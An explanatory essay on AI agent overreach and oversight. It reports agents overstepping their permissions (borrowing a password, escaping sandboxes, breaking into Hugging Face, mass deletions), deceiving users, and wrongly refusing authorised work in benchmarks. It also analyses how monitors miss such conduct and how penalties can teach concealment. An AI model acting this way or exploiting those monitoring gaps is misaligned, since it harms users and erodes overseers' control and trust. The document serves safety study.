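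The minimum contribution in Kosfeld and Falk's game is closer to a rule about what the agent may do than to monitoring, since nobody had to watch anything. This makes the experiment more relevant to overreach. The agents who reacted badly stopped asking how much would be decent to give and moved towards the least they were allowed to. An AI agent that reacted this way to a list of forbidden actions would treat everything else as permitted, and OpenAI already names that tendency as a cause of misbehaviour in its coding agents.

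None of these experiments tested whether language models react to control at all. Models may not, because they have no employer to resent and most of their relationships with users are about as abstract as Frey's markets. But they learned from human writing, in which people who feel distrusted often behave worse, and they might imitate that behavior.

### What changes when the agent is a model

An employer who monitors too much may have to pay people more to keep them. A principal with an AI agent doesn't have this cost, because the agent draws no wage and can't resign. MacKie-Mason remarks that Milgrom and Roberts mostly ignore the need to keep the worker willing, so their model loses less than one might expect when applied to AI agents. Developers can also do things with an AI agent that no employer can do with a person, and some of these make monitoring more valuable.

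Developers can retrain an agent that oversteps, and in training the deterrence model applies even if the agent doesn't fear getting caught. Suppose overstepping adds 2m to a run's reward, and a grader notices it with probability p and deducts 100 when it does. Overstepping then changes the reward by 2m − 100p on average. Training makes overstepping more common if this change is positive and less common if it is negative, so the threshold is again p = m/50.

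Developers can also set the deduction as high as they like. At 1,000, a 12% chance of detection is enough even for an agent with m = 60. But if the grader wrongly flags 2% of proper runs, each proper run loses 20 points on average, and the agent may learn to avoid legitimate work that looks suspicious. METR's warning about teaching models to hide their cheating applies here too, since the training penalises only what the grader notices.

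A monitor that is far too weak to deter or intercept oversteps can still be informative, because many copies of a model do similar work. If a model does 10,000 jobs a day and oversteps in one of every thousand, a reviewer who reads a random 1% of the jobs will find an overstep on only about one day in ten, but has about a 95% chance of finding at least one over thirty days. An employer who catches one dishonest clerk learns little about the others, but a developer who finds one overstep can search for similar cases and correct the model everywhere at once.

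Developers can test whether monitoring deters a model by replaying a run from just before an overstep. They could tell the model in some replays that a reviewer checks 1% of actions and in others that the reviewer checks 90%, then compare how often it oversteps. If the rates were the same, the principal should spend its money on intercepting oversteps rather than deterring them. The comparison is valid only if the model believes the stated figures and doesn't suspect a test.

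### How far to trust the economics

In an Alignment Forum essay, Carlier and Davidson doubt that much of the principal-agent literature applies to AI risk. They were responding to an argument by the economist Robin Hanson about a scenario in which AI systems gradually gain influence over the future. Hanson held that the scenario implied enormous *agency rents*, the extra benefits an agent gets because the principal can't monitor it perfectly, and that economists' work on agency gives little reason to expect such large rents. Carlier and Davidson conclude that the literature is compatible with the scenario but provides little evidence about how plausible it is.

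Carlier and Davidson find the literature even less informative about accidents, where an AI agent pursues its task in some harmful way that nobody foresaw. Almost all of the models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out the unforeseen actions that cause accidents. A model could drop this assumption, but Carlier and Davidson expect its conclusions to follow so directly from its assumptions that nobody would learn much.

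They also point out that the results are brittle, because a small change to an economic model can completely change the best contract. Economists rarely study agents who are more capable than their principals, and an extensive search found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They are less concerned that AI agents earn no wage, because an economic model could replace money with something else the agent wants, such as computing power. That seems right only for agents that want such a resource, and the agents in the recent incidents mostly wanted to finish their task.

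Wei Dai questioned the essay's claim that imperfect monitoring inevitably gives agents rents, since competition between agents might remove them. The essay now claims only that AI agents could get some rents. Manheim thought that work on Goodhart's law better described the problem with powerful agents. On the point about unawareness, another commenter argued that models of it should be useful because real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do. The commenter added that a model can be useful even if its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions, as with supply and demand. A further reply took the "contract" with an AI agent as a metaphor for people directly setting the agent's motivations, which makes it less important whether a court could enforce the contract.

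The commenter's defence of simple models seems sound for monitoring. The deterrence model's conclusions follow from its assumptions in one line, but they still identify what to measure, such as whether an agent keeps what it gained by overstepping. Carlier and Davidson do point to a real gap, however. A principal can penalise only conduct that a monitor recognises. Recognising a bad action is easier than predicting it. The administrator might never think to forbid using a password from an old script, but would object at once on seeing it in the log.

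The 2026 position paper *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* is much more optimistic about the economics. It considers systems in which an AI agent or a person assigns subtasks to other agents. These agents have information their supervisor lacks, and their goals may differ from the supervisor's. The paper argues that these features define a principal-agent problem, and that researchers should therefore use economists' tools to design better rules.

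In the paper's worked example, a mine owner can't see whether a worker is trying. Under a fixed wage, the worker shirks and the expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for finding gold makes the worker try harder and raises the expected profit to about $1,433. A bonus would be the wrong remedy for an agent already so driven that it digs under the neighbour's land. But the paper distinguishes rules that change payoffs from rules that limit which outcomes are possible. Deterrence depends on payoffs, and therefore on m, while interception limits outcomes and so can still work on an agent that no penalty would deter.

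The paper's main case is scheming, but its framework also covers agents that don't scheme. An agent that cares only about free disk space has a different goal from the administrator, and the administrator can't see each command as it runs, so there is hidden action even if the agent has no secret plan. The paper acknowledges that the idea of a contract with a language model is unclear, and suggests treating public release as the moment of signing.

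The paper addresses the objection that language models may not be rational enough for such theories. It replies that developers train models to optimise objective functions, which makes the assumption of rationality more natural for models than for people. This only partly supports deterrence, because training can make an agent very good at getting a result without teaching it to weigh a 20% chance of detection against a 50% one.

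The paper is most convincing when it explains why monitoring will continue to take a lot of work. Reading everything an agent did may take a person longer than doing the task, which would make delegating it pointless. The agent's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. Another model can read for much longer than a person can, but it can take in only a limited amount of text at once and tends to lose track of details in long inputs.

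## How working agents are monitored, and what that catches

AI developers use other AI models to read most of their agents' logs. Anthropic described one such system in detail in an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, a model its staff were using for coding and research.

An agent's run consists of many exchanges with the model. Each exchange has a *prompt*, which contains the instructions and normally the history of the run so far, and a *completion*, which contains the model's reasoning and next action. Anthropic used two automated monitors, both running on Claude Opus 4.6. The first read only completions. For most internal users, it covered every completion with extended reasoning from the most common harnesses, and 5% of other such completions that showed signs of tool use. The second read both prompts and completions. It covered everything the first monitor had flagged,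 a quarter of the exchanges in which an agent in a common harness took an action, and a fraction of a percent of other traffic.

A monitor that reads a random quarter of actions will still see part of most runs, because most runs are long. In a run with 10 actions, the chance that it reads at least one is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Since later prompts include the history, a sample taken late in the run can also reveal an earlier overstep, although by then the damage may be done.

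The monitors flagged about 1% of what they read. An automatic filter then removed common kinds of false alarm, including 95% of the second monitor's flags. Another tool summarised the remaining cases and picked out the most worrying ones for researchers, who read about 50 trajectories a week. If they found something strange, they reported it on the company's internal chat, and staff decided how much effort to spend on it. Staff could undo what the agent had done, look for similar cases or change how the company trained its models.

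This process couldn't pause a run, because all of the reading happened afterwards. Anthropic left that job to separate controls, such as isolated environments.

The system found several of the most dangerous actions that Mythos Preview took inside the company, and some dishonesty that nobody had noticed by other means. A monitor also flagged two accidents in which the model deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster, but neither reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the filter focused on routes to major harm, and says it would have liked to see these cases too, since they clearly violated what the user wanted. A filter built to find scheming may discard a lot of overpursuit, because an agent that deletes too much while trying to finish its task doesn't look like one working against the company.

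In tests, the monitor that read prompts flagged every synthetic transcript of dangerous or scheming behaviour, but only five of seven internal transcripts that staff had selected for recklessness or security risk. Recklessness is the category closest to overreach, so these results also suggest that the monitor may miss overreach more often than scheming, but seven transcripts are too few to prove it.

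The other monitor read only completions, so it could see the user's request only if the agent restated it. This made overreach harder to detect, because whether an action is overreach depends on the request. The monitor flagged 72% of a set of synthetic reasoning samples. In some of the samples it missed, the model considered a bad action but rejected it, which wouldn't count as overreach.

Reading logs afterwards is most useful if the agent would otherwise do the same thing again. Anthropic argues that a model which attacked at all would probably do so more than once. Suppose a model has n opportunities and independently attacks at each with probability p. The chance that it attacks exactly once is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is highest when p = 1/n. That maximum is 44% for three opportunities and falls towards 37% as n grows. So with three or more opportunities, the model is more likely than not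 to either never attack or attack at least twice.

This is weaker support than it seems, because much of the probability comes from cases where the model never acts. With the same p and a large n, a model that acts at all does so only once in about 58% of cases. Anthropic adds that a model is unlikely to have exactly this rate. At a lower rate, however, a model that acts at all is even more likely to act only once. Reviewers will soon get another chance to notice frequent overreach, but a rare and serious overstep may happen only once.

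### Judging the whole run

Many safety controls check one action at a time. Such a control could pass every step taken by the agent that borrowed the administrator's password. The steps would appear as an agent opening an old script it was allowed to read, a login with the correct password, and an administrator's account deleting a folder that nobody had opened for a year. Detecting the problem requires knowing that the system had refused the agent's own account and that the user had asked only for a clean-up.

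After its long-running model got out of a sandbox to publish a result, OpenAI also concluded that a monitor should check what outcome a sequence of actions is leading to, as well as whether each action is allowed. Its monitor checks the whole trajectory as it develops for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

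A false alarm does little harm if the monitor only pauses the run. If the monitor ended the run instead, it might throw away two days of good work, so users would want it to intervene only when a problem was nearly certain. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions. But pausing leaves the decision to someone who wants the job finished and may not understand what the agent was doing. OpenAI has also made long sessions, and the monitor's interventions, easier for users to inspect.

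When OpenAI replayed a small set of the model's earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed, what share of the misbehaviour the safeguards caught, or how often they interrupted legitimate work. Because the company already knew about these failures, the test can't show how well the monitor handles a new kind of failure.

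The severity grades are also open to question. In one missed case, stuck processes had made a machine unresponsive, and the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill. The command timed out and did nothing. Judged by its result, the incident was minor, but the command could have destroyed any unsaved work on the machine if it had run. A monitor should arguably grade what the agent tried to do, because such commands won't always fail.

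A monitor that reads one run at a time can also miss the scale of a problem. In the attack on Hugging Face, such a monitor could have caught individual agents but would not have shown how many others were involved. OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-5.6 that it also has automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations.

### Counting the alarms

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and overreach in 1% of them. A monitor catches 90% of the overreach and wrongly flags 2% of the proper runs. Of the 100 runs with overreach, it flags 90 and misses 10. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 proper runs. The monitor classifies about 98% of all runs correctly, but more than two thirds of its 288 alarms are false.

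When overreach is rarer, a smaller share of alarms are real. If only 10 runs a day contain overreach, the same monitor flags 9 of them along with about 200 proper runs, so roughly one alarm in 23 is real.

Now suppose that developers train the agents to persist more and overreach doubles to 200 runs a day. The same monitor would miss 20. To keep the misses at 10, it would have to catch 95%. In general, if a fraction q of N runs contain overreach and the company accepts M misses, the monitor has to catch a share of

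1 − M/(qN).

A better monitor might reach 95% without raising more false alarms. If the company only makes its existing monitor more sensitive, false alarms will rise too. Suppose the monitor gives every run a suspicion score and raises an alarm above some threshold. Suppose the scores are also normally distributed, with the same spread for proper runs and for runs with overreach. The original figures then imply that the two groups' average scores are about 3.3 standard deviations apart. The table shows how false alarms increase when the threshold is lowered to keep the misses at 10.

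| Runs with overreach per day | Catch rate needed | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90 | 198 |
| 200 | 95% | 190 | about 450 |
| 400 | 97.5% | 390 | about 810 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 990 | about 1,410 |

When overreach doubles from 100 runs to 200, false alarms more than double. In the last row, the monitor flags nearly a quarter of all runs. So if a stronger drive makes agents overreach more often, they need more monitoring, and the extra work falls largely on people whose agents did nothing wrong.

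People also have to review the alarms. At ten minutes each, 288 alarms take 48 hours, or a day's work for six people. A filter that discards 95% of them, as Anthropic's did, would leave about 14. Even if all 14 were real, reviewers would see only 14 of the 100 runs with overreach. That is enough to discover that a model tends to overreach, but it does little to help the users affected by the other 86 runs.

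Sending each alarm to the user who started the run, as OpenAI does, spreads the work. If 1,000 users start ten runs each per day, each user gets about two alarms a week. But most alarms are false, and users may learn to dismiss them without looking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related failure among professional reviewers, who dismissed some automated flags on faulty training environments as false alarms. As a result, those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

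### The incidents METR collected

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR collected them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and adds new cases as it finds them.

METR grades each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. OpenAI's scale instead depends on how strongly a reasonable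 user would object. An agent that openly deletes a valuable database could rank high on OpenAI's scale and fairly low on METR's, because ordinary checks would have caught it.

In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its transcript or other logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if somebody had applied it.

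The finding is good news about the agents in the catalogue, but they aren't a random sample.

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, and chose the 18 from its own tests because they looked interesting in a quick review. Anthropic may account for so many of the incidents only because it publishes more about its failures. Public accounts often contain few details, which makes the grades less certain. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, also ranked the incidents within each tier, and seven of the incidents were its own.

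A more basic problem with the finding that no agent erased the evidence is that people would probably never have found an incident where an agent succeeded in doing so, and it would not be in the catalogue. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or did not report. Most of the cases also involve models from early 2026, and later models may be better at concealment.

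Even for these 44 incidents, the finding means only that the evidence was available to read. A real monitor would still miss some of them and might notice others too late to prevent harm.

### Logs that nobody read in time

The incidents of summer 2026 showed how much depends on whether anyone actually monitors the agents. The break-in at Hugging Face surprised OpenAI, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), even though the agents had openly discussed their plans on a message board. OpenAI announced in August that it would slow development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems.

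OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases, and it found three break-ins by its own models. Its monitoring of everyday coding agents had not covered most tests of its models, especially those run by outside companies. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterward.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it had AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet. This first search missed a set of transcripts that should have been included. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, and discovered a fourth break-in, from January.

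About seven months passed between the break-in and its discovery. Anthropic could still use the log to tell the affected organisation and study the model's behaviour, but it was too late to stop the agent or to correct the tendency before the company tested its next models.

Monitoring systems can also fail without anyone noticing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) mentions an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological risks, which the company had not spotted earlier. That classifier covered a different danger, but when a monitor for agents raises few alarms, the agents may likewise be behaving well or the monitor may have stopped working. A company can tell the difference by regularly testing the monitor on known examples of overreach.

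Anthropic has since built a classifier that monitors its tests in real time. If a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its agents. During training, it uses a modified classifier, because training a model against a monitor can teach the model to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

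Anthropic also asks outside testers to continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during their runs. The testers should tell the monitor what the exercise permits. Otherwise the monitor would have to infer the limits from the request and could misjudge them just as the agent could. A security test can have a written scope, but people who ask an agent to tidy a disk rarely write one. Monitoring may therefore work less well for everyday overreach than for break-ins, even though break-ins are more serious.

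### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low, partly because people would probably detect and limit the harm. The company had previously rated this risk "very low", according to ai.rud.is. An appendix to the report describes how Anthropic monitors internal use of its models.

Three METR researchers examined the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agree on balance that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They consider the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubt its methods would have revealed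 a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not inspect the monitoring system. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. The reviewers say they made small changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all their conclusions.

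The review and METR's catalogue, in which routine monitoring could have caught everything, can both be right if agents have so far done little to hide their actions. A mediocre monitor can catch an agent that writes down what it is doing and leaves the record intact. It would be much less useful against a more capable agent that tried to hide its actions, so past catches are weak evidence of how well monitoring will work in the future.

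Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company says its models may understand how it oversees them better than its researchers believe. If so, Anthropic has less reason to be confident that the models can't exploit gaps in its oversight.

The review is also about catastrophes, and most overpursuit is far less serious. When Mythos Preview deleted those cluster jobs, the harm was not catastrophic, and a risk report could reasonably omit it. But the people running those jobs would have wanted a monitor that also looks for ordinary damage. Such a monitor would raise more alarms.

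## Limiting authority or drive instead of watching more

Somebody has to deal with every alarm a monitor raises. A principal can avoid some of that work by giving the agent fewer permissions, having it ask before risky steps, or making it push less hard toward its goal.

### Fewer permissions

Security engineers call the first approach, limiting authority, *least privilege*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a version in which an agent has only the capabilities its current task needs and must get explicit authorisation for more. An agent whose account can delete only temporary files can't delete a colleague's results, however strongly it pursues its objective and whether or not anybody is watching.

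Companies often give an agent every permission an employee in the same role might need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a narrower system on invented office tasks. A small language model predicts which of 15 permissions each task requires. Limits based on role alone removed 27.9% of the permissions an unrestricted agent would hold, weighted by risk. Adding the task-by-task prediction raised this to 84.4%. However, 21% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed, about twice the limit Noyan had set in advance for practical use.

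Losing those permissions is also a safety problem, because an agent can overreach when it meets an obstacle, as the agent on the server did when it used a password that wasn't its own. A principal who narrows an agent's permissions therefore also has to remove any passwords the agent could find.

Agents can't be relied on to limit themselves. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave agents six tools for each of 544 tasks. Any of the six could do the job, but three had more power than the task required. Six of the eleven models used an overpowered tool in more than 30% of tasks. Temporary faults, such as a dropped connection, made this more likely. GPT-5.2 started with an overpowered tool 5 times, but switched to one 13 times after trying one ordinary tool and 35 times after trying two.

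Labelling tools with how much power they have helps somewhat. On the same tasks, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that such labels cut unnecessary use of more powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the switch to those tools until the agent had tried the ordinary ones.

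Another idea is to charge the agent for each minute it holds authority. In a worked example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), a coding agent reads the code first and requests write access only when it is ready to make a fix. It holds that access for 6 minutes and spends 93 units in total, whereas requesting full access for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240. But the charge restrains an agent only if the agent takes it into account, and an agent with a stronger objective will spend more. In the paper's example of an attack, a fixed ceiling on the agent's authority, not the budget, stopped the data theft.

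The minimum permissions a task needs can also be unclear. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for programs that use their services. For 30 to 33% of the Microsoft tasks, it found more than one smallest set of permissions. These sets allowed different operations, so somebody has to choose between them.

### Fresh approval when the task changes

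Permissions that suit a task at the start may not suit it after it changes. *When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) proposes requiring new authorisation whenever the task changes materially, and leaving that decision to the surrounding system rather than the agent. On the server, moving from temporary files to a colleague's folder would be such a change.

The system has to detect the change and, like a monitor, can miss it if it checks operations one at a time. *Same Action, Different Justification* describes a test with pairs of identical actions, where only one action in each pair had a properly authorised history. AI judges that saw only the tool, its target and its settings scored close to zero on two of the types of case, including the type that required checking the chain of authorisation.

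A narrow approval at least limits what an agent can do if the approval was a mistake. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* gives the example of an employee who wants to view a dashboard. Her confirmation lets the agent submit one request for viewing access. A different dashboard or a higher level of access needs a new confirmation. For risky requests, she should have to confirm with something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint, because if the agent can press the approval button itself, a recorded approval doesn't show that she agreed.

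### An experiment with users' own rules

People could save themselves these interruptions by writing rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. The participants supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, including emails and a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

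One group approved or denied every action. Users in the second group saw only the 10 actions that an AI model had picked out beforehand, which included all 7 overreach actions. Members of the third group wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | User decides every action | Model reviews first | User writes rules |
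|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The group with its own rules blocked the least overreach. After correction for multiple comparisons, only its gap from the first group, not the second, remained statistically significant. The rules also didn't reliably save time. All three groups let most of the required actions through.

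The rules were weak because participants put off most decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the overreach when the assistant asked. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and "allow" rules had permitted the other 15. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreach actions and no required ones, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

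Users may have welcomed some of this overreach. Everyone in the third group who was asked about calling the airport to confirm the flight approved it, as did more than 80% in the other groups. Users in the three groups still approved 32%, 40% and 61% of the other overreach they were asked about. In 24 of 56 cases, users in the third group approved an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

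The day was simulated and nobody's money was at stake, so people may have been more careless than usual. Yan also recruited extra participants only for the third group, although the initial random sample gave similar results. The experiment compares whole designs, so it can't show why people with their own rules approved more. The second group's result is also a warning for monitoring, because nearly half of the overreach actions went ahead even though the model forwarded every one.

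### When an agent should ask

The agent could also decide for itself when to ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, October 2026) tests this with 156 short scenarios in which the model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The scenarios include 48 pairs designed to differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo the action, or who will see it. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent proposes either moving a thumbnail image to the trash or deleting it permanently.

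All ten models became much less willing to act when the user hadn't requested the action. When an action was irreversible, they acted 17 to 63 percentage points less often, depending on the model. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference.

Three computer science students provided the human judgements. Models went ahead in 20 to 59% of the cases where most of the students would have checked or refused, and held back in 19 to 29% of the cases where most would have acted. The students often disagreed with one another, so these figures are only a rough guide to what users want.

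All ten models also checked with users less often when they had to carry out a task than when they only judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask 47.5% of the time when judging actions, but in only 4.2% of runs when it got the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools. The two settings differed in several ways, including whether the prompt mentioned permission, so the cause is unclear. But a developer who only asks a model what it would do may overestimate how often it will check with users.

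In other tests, models were too cautious. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) gave models a proposed action and the evidence for it, and asked whether to proceed or hold. Models wrongly held authorised work 28.1% of the time and wrongly allowed unsafe work only 1.0% of the time. In one scenario, an agency had a debt notice ready for one person, and signed checks confirmed that it was lawful and correct. Twenty-four of 30 model configurations still held the notice, perhaps because the case resembled a well-known scandal over unlawful debt notices.

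*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks with simulated tools. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorised actions in requests that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of authorised tasks that looked risky. Caution doesn't have to reduce usefulness this much. Adding a small model that revised the agent's reasoning before each action raised completion of the risky-looking tasks by an average of 18 percentage points, and blocking by 5.

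These results don't rule out frequent overreach. The unauthorised tasks in AgentBoundary come from harmful requests, which developers train models to recognise. An ordinary request with unclear limits lacks those warning signs. An agent can therefore refuse legitimate work that looks dangerous and still delete the wrong folder during a clean-up. Making it more cautious in general would increase such refusals and might do little to prevent such deletions.

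### What a question is worth

Suppose an action has probability p of being overreach, would then do damage D, and asking about it costs c. If the user always answers correctly, asking is worthwhile when

p × D > c.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a colleague still needs an old folder on the server, and recreating it would take 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes. Deleting it without asking would then lose 24 minutes of work on average. If asking takes three minutes of the administrator's time, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the folder is needed is above 0.125%. For a temporary file with a 0.1% chance that deleting it would waste ten minutes of somebody's time, the expected loss is under a second, so the agent should delete it without asking.

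Users don't always answer correctly. If they stop only a share s of the overreach they are asked about, the condition becomes

s × p × D > c.

In Yan's first group, s was about 0.6. At that rate, the question about the folder saves 14 minutes instead of 24, which still justifies the interruption.

The value of s probably depends on how many questions people get. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) warns that routine prompts train users to approve even the most consequential alerts without proper review. Suppose an administrator gets five questions a day like the one about the folder and stops 90% of the overreach (s = 0.9). The questions save 108 minutes and take 15. Suppose the administrator then gets 45 more questions, about actions with an expected loss of 0.1 minutes each, and becomes less attentive, so s falls to 0.5. All 50 questions together save about 62 minutes and take 150.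 The extra questions turn a net gain of 93 minutes into a net loss of about 88, partly because they make the important questions less effective.

Chen and colleagues therefore built a small model that classifies each action as execute, ask or refuse, with a threshold the operator can adjust. It makes sense to make this decision outside the agent, because an agent that misjudges a request will also underestimate p, and one with a strong objective has a reason not to ask, since the answer might be no.

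### Settling for enough

An agent with a weaker drive would have less reason to overstep. Early stopping can weaken the drive by limiting how far training pushes a model. Another approach is to give the agent a goal it can satisfy. The economist Herbert Simon used the term *satisficing* for seeking an outcome that is good enough instead of the best one. A satisficing agent on the server would stop after freeing 600 gigabytes, and it would leave the backups alone if it had reached that figure without deleting them.

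But a satisficer has no reason to prefer a harmless way of reaching its target. If temporary files provide only 200 gigabytes, borrowing a password to free the rest satisfies the goal as well as anything else. A more general flaw, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes, is that a satisficer might build a maximiser, because maximising can be a very effective way to get a good enough result. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk.)

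The target can also be out of reach. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows that a simple learning rule, which compares each option's results with a satisfaction level, never settles on an option if that level is too high. A language model is far more complicated, but the agents given impossible hacking tasks at OpenAI also kept searching. A satisficing goal should probably include a point at which the agent reports failure and stops.

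### Choosing at random from the best options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more precise way to limit optimisation, the *quantilizer*. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the things a competent person might do. It ranks these actions by how well they serve the goal, then picks one at random from the best fraction q, with each action weighted by its probability in the trusted distribution.

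This limits the harm from anything the goal leaves out. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, and h(a) its harm, which can't be negative. The quantilizer picks a with probability at most γ(a)/q, so

expected harm ≤ Σ [γ(a)/q] h(a) = (1/q) × the trusted distribution's expected harm.

Suppose a thousand clean-up plans are equally likely, and one of them destroys the only backup, which counts as a harm of 1. Choosing a plan at random gives an expected harm of 0.001. If the harmful plan frees the most space, a maximiser always chooses it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses at random among the best hundred plans, so its expected harm is 0.01, equal to the limit of 0.001/0.1.

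The price is a worse result on average. If the plans' results are normally distributed, the trade-off looks like this:

| q | Average result, in standard deviations above an ordinary plan | Limit on expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 |

Each tenfold cut in q improves the result by less than the one before, but multiplies the possible harm by ten. A quantilizer also rarely produces exceptional results. If only one attempt in 10,000 would solve a hard problem, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 solves it at most once in 1,000 tries on average, which developers who want an agent to disprove a famous conjecture won't accept.

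According to the LessWrong post *when to use quantilization*, no strategy offers a better guarantee than quantilization if the effects missing from the goal can only be harmful. If those effects could be enormously good or bad, only imitating the trusted distribution would give any guarantee.

A developer could approximate a quantilizer by sampling several answers from a language model and choosing randomly among those with the highest scores. A comment on *explained simply quantilizers* suggests that taking the best of N samples is almost as good. The harm limit supports this, because best-of-N sampling makes no answer more than N times as likely as before, so the best of ten has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Both methods need many samples per answer, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* questions whether the advantage justifies the extra computation.

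Recent tests of weaker optimisation mostly concern this kind of sampling. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) found that hedging against errors in the proxy, instead of fully trusting its highest scores, reduced reward hacking. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block found a similar benefit from a pessimistic method that lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers. These results are encouraging for choosing single answers, but long agent runs are a harder case.

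### Why long tasks are harder

If an agent quantilizes each step separately, the limits can multiply. With q = 0.1, a particular sequence of three steps can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as in the trusted distribution. If the expected harm under the trusted distribution is 0.001, the limit on the agent's expected harm is then 1, which is no protection if 1 is the worst possible harm. The post *quantilal control for finite mdps* extends quantilizers to many-step problems, but it assumes that costs are independent, which is false when one deletion is harmless only because another copy still exists.

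An agent could instead quantilize over whole runs, which keeps the limit at 10. It would then have to compare many complete runs before carrying one out. It can't try them on the real server, because the first one might delete the backup, so it needs an accurate simulation.

Obtaining the trusted distribution is an even bigger problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on the theory of AI agents, raises the question of where such distributions would come from. Nobody has records of a thousand careful administrators cleaning up this particular server. A language model that imitates people could substitute for those records, but developers then train it to finish tasks, and that training causes some of the overreach.

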